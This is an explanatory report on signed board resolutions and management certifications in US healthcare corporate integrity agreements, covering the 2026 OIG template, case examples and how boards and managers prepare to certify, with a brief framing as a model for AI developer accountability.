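# Board resolutions and management certifications in healthcare corporate integrity agreements, and their use for AI safety

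## What a corporate integrity agreement is and who signs what

A corporate integrity agreement (CIA) is a contract between a health care company and the Office of Inspector General of the US Department of Health and Human Services (OIG, or HHS-OIG in the titles of its documents). OIG investigates fraud against Medicare, Medicaid and other federal health care programs. A company usually signs a CIA when it settles a fraud case. For five years, the company runs a compliance program on the agreed terms, pays outsiders to test it and reports to OIG every year. In return, OIG gives up its right to bar the company from the federal programs over the conduct in the settlement.

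That yearly report includes statements that people sign in their own names. Every director signs a resolution on the compliance program, certain managers certify their own departments, and the chief executive and the compliance officer vouch for the report as a whole. A regulator could ask for similar signatures on safety from the executives and directors of frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The value of those signatures would depend a good deal on the rules and procedures around them, and health care has about two decades of experience with such rules and procedures.

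### From a fraud settlement to an agreement

Most cases start under the False Claims Act, the federal law against knowingly submitting false claims for payment to the government. A claim can be false even if the billed service was provided. For example, if a laboratory pays doctors for referrals, it violates the Anti-Kickback Statute, and the claims it then sends to Medicare count as false. A private person with evidence of fraud can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. Slightly more than half of the agreements it reviewed in *Office of Inspector General's Use of Agreements to Protect the Integrity* (2018) followed whistleblower suits of this kind.

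The Department of Justice (DOJ) then negotiates the money and the legal claims while OIG's lawyers negotiate the CIA. GAO found that the CIA negotiations usually take one to four months. The company typically admits no liability, according to HHS-OIG's public guide, *Corporate Integrity Agreements*.

OIG's leverage in these talks is exclusion. Federal health care programs will not pay for anything that an excluded person or company furnishes, orders or prescribes, which can force a business that depends on Medicare patients to close. The law requires OIG to exclude anyone convicted of patient abuse or of certain crimes against the programs. Without a conviction, OIG can choose whether to exclude. It excluded 2,837 people and businesses in fiscal 2025, according to HHS-OIG's budget request for 2027, but it excludes few that settle. Between fiscal 2011 and GAO's review, it used its discretion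 to exclude 65 that had also settled with DOJ.

For everyone else, OIG chooses from a scale of responses based on the future risk it thinks the company poses. It considers the conduct, how the company behaved during the investigation, what it has done to improve, and its compliance history. The most severe response is exclusion, followed by a CIA. For lower-risk companies, OIG may take no further action but reserve its right to exclude them. It may also release that right without requiring anything in return, for example when the company reported the fraud itself. Among companies that settled in fiscal 2016 and 2017, GAO counted 260 cases in which OIG reserved the right and 42 in which it released it without requiring anything in return. OIG signed no more than 83 agreements in any year GAO examined, so a company that settled in those two years was more likely to remain subject to possible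 exclusion under a reserved right than to sign a CIA.

A company can also refuse to sign a CIA. OIG then puts it on a public "heightened scrutiny" list and monitors it without its consent, by auditing it or referring its claims for review. Bass, Berry & Sims' *HHS-OIG Year in Review* reports that a listing lasts ten years, that OIG added three organizations in 2025, and that large corporations, health systems and academic medical centers have preferred the list to a CIA. The law firm finds the practical consequences of being listed unclear. HHS-OIG recorded another refusal, by Negril Incorporated, on September 21, 2026. So the threat behind a CIA is real but not overwhelming, at least for a company that doubts OIG would exclude it.

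### How many agreements there are

GAO counted 652 agreements that OIG entered into between July 2005 and July 2017. Of these, 619 came with a DOJ settlement, and in the other 33 OIG acted on its own exclusion authority. The total includes integrity agreements, a version for individual practitioners and small businesses that now usually runs for three years. Integrity agreements made up about a quarter of the total from 2010 onward.

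The number of agreements in effect fell by 44 percent between 2006 and 2016, which OIG officials attributed to a deliberate focus on the riskiest companies. In 2006 they set a threshold of $100,000 in damage to the programs, below which they would not normally seek an agreement. In 2014 they raised it to $500,000 for small entities and $1 million for larger ones, though a danger to patients can still lead to an agreement when the damage is lower.

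Bass, Berry & Sims counted 28 new CIAs in 2022, 19 in 2023, 24 in 2024 and 15 in 2025. HHS-OIG's *What's New* (2026) shows at least 11 for 2026 by the middle of November. HHS-OIG's database, *OIG Corporate Integrity Agreements*, lists 339 agreements. Some of these are probably not in force, because users can filter the list by status and OIG's updates include closed and suspended agreements.

### The three signed statements

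HHS-OIG's *Corporate Integrity Agreement* with Modern Nuclear, Inc. shows most clearly who signs what. It took effect on April 10, 2026 and uses OIG's newest text.

| Statement | Who signs | When | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | Every member of the board | After each one-year reporting period | OIG, in the annual report |
| Management certification | The president, the chief executive and any other manager OIG names | For each reporting period | The company, and OIG in the annual report |
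| Report certification | The chief executive and the compliance officer, separately | With the implementation report and with each annual report | OIG |

The three statements differ in what the signer has to know. A director is responsible for the compliance program as a whole, a manager for one department, and the two officers for the truth of the report and the company's compliance with the agreement. The chief executive appears in at least two rows, and in all three if he or she is also a director. A false statement in any of them can cost the company money and, in the worst case, lead to the exclusion it signed the agreement to avoid.

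OIG can choose which other managers must certify. HHS-OIG's *Family Health Care Associates Corporate Integrity Agreement*, also from 2026, lists the managing member and the director of operations first, because the company is an LLC and has different offices. Two outsiders also sign certifications, but only of their own independence. They are the Compliance Expert, whom the board hires to assess the program, and the independent review organization (IRO), which tests the company's transactions.

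### The timetable

Every deadline runs from the effective date, which is the day the last party signs. For Modern Nuclear the calendar works out as follows.

| Date | What the company must have done |
|---|---|
| July 9, 2026 (90 days) | Appointed the compliance officer and the compliance committee, hired the Compliance Expert and the IRO, trained the directors, written its policies and training plan, and set up its risk assessment and its internal reporting channels |
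| August 8, 2026 (120 days) | Sent OIG the implementation report, with the first report certifications |
| April 9, 2027 | Reached the end of the first reporting period |
| June 8, 2027 (60 days later) | Delivered the first annual report, with all three kinds of statement |

The cycle then repeats until the fifth reporting period ends on April 9, 2031, and the last annual report is due that June. OIG keeps its rights to inspect and penalize for 120 days after it receives that report, or longer if it asks for more documents.

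The chief executive and the compliance officer have to certify compliance four months into the agreement, when most of what they are vouching for is a month old. The directors adopt their resolution after the reporting period closes, and the annual report that contains it is due 60 days after the close, so a board that begins its inquiry in April will be rushed. Within those 60 days, the board has to finish its inquiry, the managers have to certify, and the IRO has to deliver its findings on a random sample of 50 of the year's financial arrangements with sources or recipients of referrals.

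Modern Nuclear's board needs a Compliance Expert's review only for the first and fourth reporting periods, although *OIG Overhauls Corporate Integrity Agreements* (2026), an alert from the law firm Barnes & Thornburg, describes the expert's report as part of every annual report. For the other three years, the directors sign without a new outside opinion on the program as a whole. Before the fourth period ends, they must also approve a plan for the program after the CIA ends.

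### How the text developed

The early model for board duties is the agreement that Tenet Healthcare, a hospital chain, signed in 2006. It required the directors themselves, not only management, to review the compliance program. OIG began asking for management certifications more widely around 2012.

Around the same time as Tenet, OIG was also using a much less demanding arrangement called a Certification of Compliance Agreement. A company that already had a reasonable compliance program described it in a declaration, then certified annually for three years that it was maintaining the program. It did not send detailed annual reports. OIG officials told GAO that the certifications were difficult to verify without such detail, and that the agreements allowed too little oversight for the work it took to write them. By 2010 OIG had stopped using them. These agreements are the closest OIG has come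 to testing certification more or less on its own, though they were not a controlled experiment.

The current text dates from 2026. OIG presented it on April 30 at a Health Care Compliance Association conference, using as its example the agreement it had signed with Kinex Medical Company on March 2. Kinex, which sells knee, shoulder and hip braces, had agreed to pay $6,925,000 over allegedly false claims after a whistleblower came forward, according to the DOJ announcement reproduced in HHS-OIG's *Corporate Integrity Agreement with Kinex Medical Company, LLC*. Modern Nuclear signed the new text about three weeks before the conference.

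Arnold & Porter's *Inside OIG's New CIA Template* (2026) and Hall Render's *OIG's New CIA Template Enhances Compliance Obligations for Health Care Organizations* (2026), both written by law firms for their clients, agree on most of what changed:

- The compliance officer must be able to deal with other senior leaders as an equal and go to the board at any time. He or she may not run or report to the legal or finance departments, and may not handle billing, coding or contracting. Hall Render counts ten listed duties where there used to be four.
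- The board must have at least one independent member, and must hire a Compliance Expert and answer the expert's report in writing. OIG used to require an expert only in some agreements.
- The compliance committee has to include leaders from a long list of departments, information technology and artificial intelligence among them.
- The yearly risk assessment now follows five fixed steps: identify the risks, assess how severe they are, rank them, draw up work or audit plans, and monitor whether the plans work.
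- Employees must have a way to reach the compliance staff without going through a supervisor, and the company has to log every report, whatever channel it came by.
- For payments to and from referral sources, the company must check that people actually did the work and used the equipment or space it paid for. It also has to keep much fuller records of how it arrived at a fair price.
- The annual report must disclose whether the company used generative AI in its compliance program or in writing the report. If it did, it has to explain how and verify that it checked the output.

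HHS-OIG's agreement with Modern Nuclear requires the board to meet at least quarterly to oversee the compliance program. It mentions a private session with the compliance officer, without executives or lawyers in the room, only as an example of how the board might do this, so a board could argue that the session is optional. Both law firms overstate the requirement by describing quarterly private sessions as compulsory.

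The Modern Nuclear agreement is also narrower in at least one way than HHS-OIG's *Patient Choice Laboratories Corporate Integrity Agreement* (2025), signed the previous September. Its term "Excluded Person" covers only people whom OIG has excluded. The earlier agreement used "Ineligible Person," which also covered people with a conviction that would lead to exclusion but had not yet done so.

Most of the larger changes make it harder for the people who sign to claim they weren't told about a problem. A director, for example, now has an outside expert to consult at least twice in five years and a compliance officer with fewer reasons to distort the truth.

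### Quest Diagnostics

The most prominent company to sign since the revision is Quest Diagnostics, the laboratory chain. It paid $13,014,576 plus interest to settle allegations that, between July 2013 and August 2022, it gave doctors and health care executives free entertainment, including suite seats at New York Giants games, to win referrals (U.S. Department of Justice, *Quest Diagnostics, Inc. Pays over $13 Million to Settle Allegations*, 2026). Its CIA took effect on November 5, 2026 and runs for five years (Morningstar, *Quest Diagnostics Pays $13 Million to Settle Illegal Kickback Allegations*, 2026).

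Quest's agreement very probably follows the new template. By then, OIG had presented that text as its standard for six months and had already used it for companies as different as Modern Nuclear and Family Health Care Associates. But this is an unconfirmed inference from the dates, and OIG does adjust its templates to the company and the conduct. If the usual terms apply, OIG should receive the first resolution from Quest's directors by January 3, 2028.

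Quest's earlier agreement, HHS-OIG's *Quest Diagnostics Incorporated Corporate Integrity Agreement* (2009), already required the company's compliance officer to report to the chief executive and brief a board committee at least quarterly. The officer could not be, or work under, the general counsel or the chief financial officer. Repeat signers are unusual. GAO found only 15 entities with more than one agreement in twelve years, and OIG officials said these were generally large corporations whose agreements covered different parts of the business. If the 2009 agreement ran for the normal five years, it was still in force when, according to the government, the free football tickets began.

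## How a board reaches its annual resolution

If Quest signed HHS-OIG's usual terms, its directors will have to adopt a two-sentence statement that the board has looked into how the compliance program operates and has concluded that the program is effective. Most of the work comes in the year before they sign it. A board can add to the wording that HHS-OIG used for Modern Nuclear in 2026 but can't remove any of it.

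### What the words commit a director to

The resolution opens by stating that the board "has made a reasonable inquiry" into the program's operations. OIG does not define "reasonable" in the agreement or list steps that would satisfy it. It requires only that the inquiry cover the performance of the compliance officer and the compliance committee. The directors do not have to test claims or contracts themselves.

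The resolution also attributes the inquiry to the board as a whole, so a director who missed three of four meetings could sign it and the statement would be literally true if the others did the work. OIG uses more personal wording elsewhere in the same annual report, where the chief executive and the compliance officer each certify that "he or she" has made reasonable inquiry into the report's contents.

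The board then states its conclusion "based on its inquiry and review." If the board did not inquire or review, that statement is false, even if its conclusion about the program is correct.

The board states its conclusion only "to the best of its knowledge." This qualifier protects directors whom management has deceived, but not directors who failed to look, because the sentence about the inquiry has no qualifier. However, it also gives boards a reason to avoid finding things out, since the less a board knows, the more it can truthfully sign. The resolution's value therefore depends heavily on how much inquiry counts as reasonable.

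OIG also doesn't say whose knowledge counts as the board's. For example, the chief executive may sit on the board and know of a complaint the other directors haven't heard about. The cautious assumption is that the board knows whatever any of its members knows. The chair can easily address this by asking each director before the vote whether they know of anything that contradicts the resolution, and recording the answers in the minutes.

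The vaguest phrase is "an effective compliance program." The best guide to its meaning is HHS-OIG's *General Compliance Program Guidance* (2023), which is voluntary advice for the whole industry. Barnes & Thornburg regards the 2026 agreements as codifying the guidance's principles. HHS-OIG accepts in the guidance that even a strong program will turn up problems, and it advises a compliance officer who never receives a worrying report to consider having the program reviewed. So the directors are certifying, roughly, that violations come to light and someone corrects them, not that the company broke no rules.

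OIG does not specify how effective the program must be or on what date. "Has implemented" could describe the program on the day of signing, even if it barely worked for the first nine months of the period. The program must also be effective in meeting both the rules of the federal health care programs and the requirements of the CIA. The CIA's requirements are usually easier to check because many have a deadline or a number.

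Managers and the two certifying officers acknowledge that the United States will rely on their statements, but the directors' resolution includes no such acknowledgment. This probably makes little difference to the company's exposure to penalties, because OIG can penalize any false statement made to it under the agreement.

Every member of the board must sign, which in effect gives each director a veto. The agreement has no procedure for a split board. If one of five directors refuses, the board has no resolution that meets the terms and presumably has to explain why. OIG used to allow either the whole board or a designated committee to sign, as described in *Practical Guidance for Health Care Governing Boards on Compliance Oversight* (Matos, Heimer and colleagues, 2015), a guide that OIG wrote with three professional associations.

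### The board's year

Under the 2026 text, the board needs only one independent member, someone who is not an owner, employee or executive. In 2015, HHS-OIG required a majority of independent directors at Millennium Health. Even one independent member can hold up the resolution if he or she is willing to oppose the rest of the board, because every member has to sign it.

Some companies have no board. Family Health Care Associates told HHS-OIG that it had none, and the agency agreed that the owners would carry out the board's functions. The rule about an independent member will apply only if the company creates a board, and until then the owners are inquiring into the compliance program of their own business.

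Directors first take training on how to oversee a health care company. Anyone who joins the board later has 30 days to complete it. The training must cover OIG's guidance for boards, so a director who has taken it can't easily claim not to have known what OIG expects.

At its quarterly meetings on the compliance program, the board hears from the compliance officer, judges how well the officer and the committee are doing, and makes sure both have enough authority, independence and resources. It must also "periodically" evaluate whether the committee's risk assessment process works. OIG sets no interval, but the risk assessment and the resolution are both annual, so once a year is the sensible minimum. To do this, the directors might ask whether the committee had identified the risks that later caused problems and whether its planned audits took place.

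Private sessions with the compliance officer are arguably optional under the agreement, but in its 2023 guidance HHS-OIG recommends setting time aside for one at every quarterly meeting. Matos and colleagues give a practical reason to schedule them regularly. If the board calls a private session only when something has gone wrong, executives will wonder why it is meeting without them.

Each of these steps leaves records. OIG receives some of them in the company's reports and has to ask for the rest.

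| What the board does | What OIG receives automatically | What OIG can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Completes its training | Topics, length and dates | Training materials and proof that the training took place |
| Hears from the compliance officer | The date of each report to the board | Written documentation of those reports |
| Evaluates the risk assessment process | A summary of risks, audits and corrective plans | The work plans, audit reports and corrective plans themselves |
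| Considers the Compliance Expert's report | The report and the board's response | Materials the expert gave the board, and minutes of their meetings |
| Adopts the resolution | The signed resolution | The information the board relied on |

OIG used to receive more of this information without asking. *Corporate Integrity Agreement Developments*, a presentation by OIG lawyer Caucci, lists a description of the materials the board had reviewed among the things boards submitted. Under the 2026 text, OIG learns what the directors read only if it requests the file. None of these lists includes the minutes of ordinary board meetings, but OIG's general right to inspect the company's records should cover them.

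The company has to keep its records for six years from the effective date. For Modern Nuclear, that period ends in April 2032, only ten months after the last annual report is due. Directors who might have to defend their final resolution would be wise to keep the file longer.

### The Compliance Expert

The Compliance Expert can't be someone the company employs or engages, and must have no current or past relationship with it that would make a reasonable person question the expert's objectivity. The expert's certification of independence has to summarize any relationships with the company, so OIG can judge for itself.

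OIG has less control over the expert than over the IRO. OIG can reject the company's choice of IRO within 30 days and can later force the company to replace the IRO. The agreement has no similar procedure for the expert, though OIG receives the expert's name and credentials in the implementation report. The company also may not use attorney-client privilege to withhold information about the IRO's work, but the terms for the expert contain no such ban.

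The expert reviews how effective the program is and writes a report that describes the review and any recommendations. The report doesn't have to include an overall verdict, so the directors may have to decide for themselves whether a program with, say, six recommended improvements is "effective."

Their written response to the report must include corrective action plans for the recommendations. OIG receives the report, the response and the resolution together. This makes it riskier to sign carelessly, because OIG can compare the board's claim that the program is effective with an expert's list of its faults.

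Matos and colleagues, citing Delaware's corporate law, note that directors can generally rely on expert advice in carrying out their duties. This should reassure directors in the first and fourth years, when they have a new expert report, but much less in the other years unless the board pays for another review. HHS-OIG has more flexibility under its agreement with Family Health Care Associates, which lets it move the expert's reviews or require an additional one.

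Matos and colleagues cite twelve of the earlier agreements that required an expert, dating from 2006 to 2014 and including those with Tenet, Bayer HealthCare, Novartis and Johnson & Johnson. *Board Oversight is a Key Determinant in Corporate Integrity Agreements* (Kusserow, 2017) reported that OIG was deciding whether to impose duties on a board based on how much oversight it found during the negotiations. Until 2026, a requirement for an expert was therefore a sign that OIG had doubts about that particular board.

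Quest's 2009 agreement is one of the twelve agreements, so having an expert apparently did not prevent the alleged free entertainment. One company is weak evidence, especially since an expert who reviews a compliance program may never see the entertainment budget.

### What OIG regards as adequate inquiry

OIG's two main guides for boards are the best available evidence of what OIG would consider a reasonable inquiry, but they are not binding. OIG describes the 2023 guidance as voluntary, and Matos and colleagues state that their guide sets no particular standard of conduct.

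Corporate law requires less of directors than the resolution does. In the 1996 case *Caremark*, a Delaware court held that directors must make sure the company has a reporting system reasonably designed to bring them timely and accurate information about legal compliance. Directors who sign the resolution must also judge whether the compliance program works.

For Matos and colleagues, oversight depends on asking management the right questions. They advise boards to get separate, independent reports from the people in charge of audit, compliance, human resources, legal, quality and information technology. That way no single executive controls what the directors hear. The reports could cover:

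- internal and external investigations, and serious issues from audits
- how many calls the hotline receives and what they are about
- every allegation of material fraud or of misconduct by senior management
- every exception that management has made to the code of conduct.

The directors should also watch other companies. When a similar organization gets into trouble publicly, they should ask their own managers what would prevent the same problem at their company.

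The guide also suggests dashboards and scorecards, so that directors aren't overwhelmed by detail. These are less reliable if the managers under review choose what goes on them, so a board that uses a dashboard should also look at some of the underlying material, such as a sample of entries from the log of employee reports.

HHS-OIG's 2023 guidance is more detailed on the compliance officer and the compliance committee, whose performance the resolution specifically covers. The officer should discuss each quarterly report with the directors in person and be able to raise difficult risks without fear for his or her job or pay. The board should regularly ask whether the program has enough staff and money for the company's size. It should see the committee's attendance figures and get a report at least once a year on whether the company has dealt with the risks the committee identified.

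OIG also wants the board to order periodic reviews of the whole program, with the reviewers reporting directly to the board. The reviews should assess each of the seven elements OIG expects in a compliance program, from written policies to the correction of violations. After a large compliance failure, the board should consider using an outside reviewer. OIG publishes a toolkit of possible measures for these reviews but warns against treating it as a checklist.

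The guidance is fairly clear about whom directors should hear from and how often, but much less clear about how thoroughly they should investigate. A board could follow nearly all of it without reading a complaint file or speaking to an employee below the executive level, and OIG might still accept the inquiry as reasonable.

### When the board cannot adopt the resolution

A board that can't adopt the resolution must explain why in writing and describe the steps it is taking to implement an effective program. HHS-OIG's (2013) agreement with Hutchinson Regional Medical Center required the explanation to be part of the resolution, so the directors signed the explanation. The 2026 text requires only a written explanation from the board.

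An honest explanation does not breach the agreement, but a false resolution can cost the company up to $50,000 and give OIG grounds for exclusion. A board with serious doubts should therefore prefer to explain them, though it might be reluctant to for several reasons.

Most importantly, the explanation goes to the agency that can penalize the company for the underlying failures. It may also become public, because anyone can request government records under the Freedom of Information Act, and the company can ask OIG to withhold only trade secrets and confidential or privileged business information. A shareholder's lawyer could use a statement from the directors that the compliance program doesn't work in a lawsuit. The explanation also puts the chief executive in a difficult position, since he or she has to certify in the same annual report that the company complies with the agreement, apart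 from any exceptions the report describes.

The word "effective" is also vague enough that a reluctant board can usually find a reading of it that its program satisfies.

The board of Broward Health, a public hospital district in Florida, did refuse, at least in part. Broward had paid $69.5 million in September 2015 to settle allegations about its financial relationships with doctors. The Justice Department noted that liability had not been determined. Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Broward Health interim CEO ousted over anti-kickback accusations* that, during the agreement, the board dismissed its interim chief executive after an independent review found potential kickback violations.

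Bricker's *A look behind the curtain* describes how the board split its resolution. The board found that the program had been effective in meeting federal health care requirements, but was "unable to conclude" that it had been effective in meeting the obligations of the corporate integrity agreement.

In June 2019 Broward paid a penalty of $690,000. According to HHS-OIG's *Florida Hospital District Pays CIA Stipulated Penalty*, the district was penalized because it had not written the required policies on kickbacks and self-referral, trained all of its employees, or followed the procedures for its financial arrangements and its disclosure program. These failures breached the CIA, and the board had declined to confirm that the district was complying with it, although the penalty and the resolution may concern different years.

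Other boards besides Broward's have probably refused. Broward is a public body, so outsiders can see its decisions more easily than those of a private company, which would send its explanation to OIG and have little reason to tell anyone else.

### A worked example

A hypothetical company runs imaging centers and has an agreement on the 2026 terms, effective January 1, 2027. Its five directors are the chief executive, two owners, a retired radiologist, and an independent member who used to run compliance at a hospital. The first annual report is due on February 29, 2028. On January 20 the Compliance Expert sends the board a report listing four weaknesses, and the directors meet on February 14 to decide whether they can sign the resolution.

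| Weakness | Position on February 14 | What the board should record |
|---|---|---|
| The company never checked 14 contractors against the exclusion lists | Closed: it has now checked all 14 and found no one on the lists | The results, and who showed them to the board |
| 30 of 200 employees missed their training | Closed: all 30 have completed it | The training records and the completion date |
| Staff take about nine days to log employees' reports, and the limit is three | Open: a new system starts in April | Whether the delays held up any investigation, and what staff will do until April |
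| 6 of 40 contracts with referring doctors have no logs showing that the doctors did the work | Open: the company stopped the payments on January 25, and lawyers have found proof of the work for four contracts | The findings on each contract, and a date for the last two |

The slow logging breaches the CIA, but it doesn't make the whole program ineffective if the company still investigates the reports properly. The contracts are more serious, because payments to doctors for work they never did could be kickbacks. If the company were still making those payments, the board could not honestly sign. The knowledge qualifier would not help, because the directors have known about the problem since January 20.

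I expect most boards would sign now, and they could defend doing so. They should add a paragraph to the standard wording that names both open weaknesses, who is responsible for fixing them and by when. But the case is close, and a stricter director could argue that a company with no logs for 6 of its 40 contracts does not have a program that is effective in meeting the CIA's requirements. If that director refuses to sign, the board will have to send OIG an explanation instead.

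The board could also ask OIG for an extension so that it can finish reviewing the last two contracts. OIG must receive the request at least a day before the deadline. If the lawyers conclude that a violation probably occurred, the company must report it to OIG within 30 days, whatever the board decides about the resolution.

The minutes should list the documents the directors received and when they received them. They should also record the main questions to the expert and the compliance officer, the answers, and why the board thinks the open weaknesses don't make the program ineffective. They should note any private meeting between the board and the compliance officer. The directors should approve their response to the expert before they vote on the resolution, because they can hardly judge the program before deciding what to do about its faults.

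Now suppose the same five people sign without an inquiry. They receive the expert's report on the evening of February 27 and hold a 20-minute call the next day, with compliance ninth on the agenda. According to the minutes, the compliance officer "gave an update" and the directors approved the resolution unanimously. Two of the signature pages are dated before the expert's report arrived, and management sends the directors its draft response to the expert an hour after the vote.

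The resolution that OIG receives could be identical in both cases. To tell the cases apart, OIG would have to request the file and compare the dates. Even then, a good lawyer can write thorough minutes for a board that wasn't paying attention. OIG can also interview directors who consent and ask why they thought six contracts without logs were compatible with an effective program.

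## How managers certify their own departments

A board usually learns that contracts lack logs or that bills contain errors only if a department manager reports it. OIG uses the yearly management certification to get that information in writing.

Managers have to certify that their departments follow all the rules, which is a stronger claim than the directors' statement that the compliance program catches violations.

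### Who has to certify

Modern Nuclear's 2026 agreement names only the president and the chief executive as certifying managers, though HHS-OIG can add others. The 2025 agreement with Patient Choice Laboratories also named the heads of finance and operations and the laboratory director (HHS-OIG, 2025).

OIG can add anyone the Modern Nuclear agreement covers to the list of people who must certify, including ordinary employees and outside contractors who do billing or coding. The agreement sets no deadline for adding people, so OIG could presumably wait until an annual report shows that a department is badly run and then require its manager to certify.

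Agreements with drug companies list more managers. HHS-OIG's 2020 agreement with Indivior, which makes treatments for opioid addiction, named nine. Most of them ran a whole function, such as regulatory affairs or US sales and marketing. In August 2026, HHS-OIG listed 16 job titles for a smaller drug company, Veloxis Pharmaceuticals. They include the chief commercial officer, the vice president of sales, three regional business directors, the executives responsible for two of the company's drugs, and the chief medical officer. Neither list includes the chief executive.

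The Veloxis list probably covers several levels of the same hierarchy. If the regional directors report to the vice president of sales, and the vice president to the chief commercial officer, OIG will receive a separate statement from each level about the same sales force. If a regional director admits a problem and the vice president doesn't mention it, OIG can ask why.

Orthofix, which sells devices that help bones heal, signed an agreement in 2012 that determined who had to certify by starting from departments instead of job titles. The company had agreed to pay $34.2 million to settle a whistleblower's allegations, including that it falsified certificates stating that patients needed its devices. It denied the allegations, except for what a subsidiary would admit in pleading guilty to obstructing a federal audit.

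The agreement that Orthofix (2012) filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission required certifications from the chief executive and from the presidents and finance chiefs of the spine and orthopedics businesses. The company then had to add enough other executives to cover every unit involved in government reimbursement, promotion, sales, contracting, payments to referral sources or compliance. This rule kept those units covered even after a reorganization, when a fixed list of titles can leave a department without a signer.

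The newer idea in the Orthofix agreement was probably its requirement that every relevant unit have a signer. The law firm Holland & Knight wrote that the agreement "broke new ground" in the scope and depth of its certifications. But three years earlier, HHS-OIG's agreement with Quest had already reached far down the company, with certifying employees who included vice presidents, sales directors and the managing directors of business units.

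### What the manager signs

The 2026 certification begins with the manager's statement that he or she has been trained on the compliance requirements and understands them. The knowledge qualifier does not apply to this statement, and OIG can check it against the company's training records. Signing it makes it hard for a manager to claim later that he or she did not know the rules.

The manager then accepts that the job includes ensuring the department's compliance with federal program rules, the CIA and the company's own policies. This makes it harder to argue later that compliance was someone else's job. It is awkward for a manager who has no say over hiring or budget, because he or she accepts responsibility for things other people decide.

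The manager then certifies that, to the best of their knowledge, the department "is in compliance with all applicable" program requirements and with the CIA. This statement, the central one in the certification, does not cover company policies. If a billing department ignored an internal rule that two people must check expensive claims, the statement would still be true unless the lapse also broke a program requirement or the CIA.

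The safer reading of the certification is that it covers the whole year, because OIG requires one for each reporting period. A manager who ended a violation in November should therefore disclose it, even though he or she could argue from the present tense that the department "is" compliant at the time of signing in January.

Complying with "all" requirements is close to impossible for a busy department, since anyone who sends out 20,000 claims a year will get some wrong. The knowledge qualifier lets an honest manager sign anyway, but it also rewards managers for not looking for problems, as it does directors.

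Finally, the manager acknowledges that the company and the United States will rely on the certification. The reference to the company is new in 2026. It gives a chief executive better grounds to trust the statement and gives the company a clearer reason to dismiss someone who lied in it. It could also make it easier for executives to blame a subordinate.

### What changed between 2012 and 2026

Indivior's wording was standard for its time. Caucci had presented almost the same text in 2018, without the references to Food and Drug Administration rules that a drug company needs.

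| | Orthofix, 2012 | Indivior, 2020 | 2026 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | On the requirements for the manager's department | On the requirements for the manager's department | On compliance requirements generally |
| What the signer claims to have done | Only the chief executive claims to have made a reasonable inquiry | Taken steps to promote compliance | Nothing beyond training |
| Known exceptions | The wording allows them | No provision | The manager lists them below the certification |
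| If the manager can't certify | Gives the reasons and the steps under way | Gives the reasons | Gives the reasons |
| How the manager prepares | No stated method | Follows a written company process | Draws on sources within his or her own area |
| Who relies on the statement | Not stated | The United States | The company and the United States |

The most useful addition in the 2026 text is the provision for exceptions, which lets a manager sign and disclose a violation on the same page. Under Indivior's wording, a manager who knew of one violation in an otherwise well-run department had to either refuse to certify or sign a false statement. Most people in that position will look for a reason to think the violation doesn't count.

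OIG did not bring back the requirement in Orthofix's agreement to describe what the company was doing about a problem. In 2026, an exception doesn't need to include a number, a cause or a deadline, so a statement that gives OIG almost no information, such as "some billing errors occurred," might satisfy the text.

Dropping "I have taken steps to promote such compliance" was probably a mistake. Apart from training, it was the only part of the standard certification about what the signer did during the year, and anyone could test it by asking what the steps were. The 2026 agreements require certifying managers to monitor their departments, but the managers don't have to state that they did.

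The old written process for preparing managers to certify is also gone. Indivior had 90 days to set out in writing what its managers must do before signing, such as which reports to read, which assessments to complete and which sub-certifications to obtain. *Common use of Management Certifications Clause in Contracts*, from Law Insider's database of contract language, shows the same requirement in agreements with other companies, including the testing company Progenity.

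OIG did not require a written process with several layers of signatures at a company with two certifying managers, where it would make little sense. It also did not require one at Veloxis, which has 16. A large company can now choose whether to have such a process.

### Where a manager's knowledge should come from

OIG instead requires managers to draw on sources within their own area of responsibility. Its examples are departmental metrics, dealings with the department's employees, and what the manager learns from doing the job. For a billing manager, these might be the share of claims that Medicare rejects, conversations with the people who code the claims, and noticing that one doctor's paperwork always arrives late.

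This makes it harder for a manager to sign based only on other people's signatures. A manager who consulted nothing has broken the agreement even if the department turns out to be fully compliant. However, OIG sets no minimum for what a manager must consult. It also requires only directors, not managers, to make the information they relied on available, so it would have to use its general right to inspect the company's records to see what a manager used. A sensible manager would keep a short file with the figures, the dates of conversations and the reasons for leaving anything out.

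The larger problem is that much of the best evidence about a department comes from outside it. Internal auditors, the IRO and hotline calls may reveal things that the manager has missed or would rather not discuss. Employees can complain directly to the compliance staff, so a manager may not know about a complaint concerning his or her own team. The compliance staff then have to decide how much to tell the manager before he or she signs. If they say nothing, the manager can truthfully certify a department that the company is investigating.

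### Building the chain in a large company

Companies seldom publish their internal procedures, but the agreements imply most of the steps a large company would need.

The compliance staff would first list every unit that handles federal program business and name one manager for each. Shared services and contractors are easy to miss because several departments use them but none runs them. The company also needs a rule for managers who change jobs. A manager who arrived in October may know very little about what happened in March, so the previous manager should sign a statement before leaving.

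Each manager would then answer a questionnaire. Law360 (2022) advised companies facing a comparable Justice Department certification to define the criteria before anyone certifies and to write detailed points for each. The criteria included the independence and resources of the compliance staff, oversight by senior and middle managers, and whether employees could report misconduct anonymously.

Those criteria suit a whole company better than a department. A manager in a hurry can easily answer yes to "Is your department compliant?" without checking. A billing manager needs narrower questions with factual answers, such as how many audit findings are overdue or how many claims the department corrected after payment.

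Sub-certifications work best when they are narrower than the manager's certification. A coding supervisor might certify that every coder finished the required training and that the team corrected every error found in the last audit. The manager can check both statements in an afternoon. If the supervisor instead repeats the manager's statement about all applicable requirements, the company learns very little.

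Before the managers sign, the compliance, audit and legal staff should meet with them to compare their answers with other records. If the head of sales reports no open problems but internal audit has recorded two, the staff should use the meeting to find out whether the head of sales disagrees with the auditors or never read their report.

Someone also has to decide where to send each exception. A department can usually fix late training itself by a set deadline. A probable violation of the law should go to the compliance officer immediately, because the company can't wait for the annual report to disclose it. The chief executive needs the complete list before signing the report certification, or the certification will leave out problems the company already knows about.

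If supervisors, managers and executives have to sign in turn during the 60 days before the annual report is due, each level gets less than three weeks, even without allowing time for the board to read the results. It would be easier to send out the questionnaires in the last quarter of the reporting period and ask for an update when the period ends.

### Whether the chain helps

With a chain of signatures, a supervisor who knows about a problem has to disclose it or sign something false. Without one, the supervisor could simply not bring it up, which most people find easier than lying in writing. Holland & Knight thought OIG clearly believed that more signers and broader certifications would improve compliance, but added that it remained to be seen whether OIG was right.

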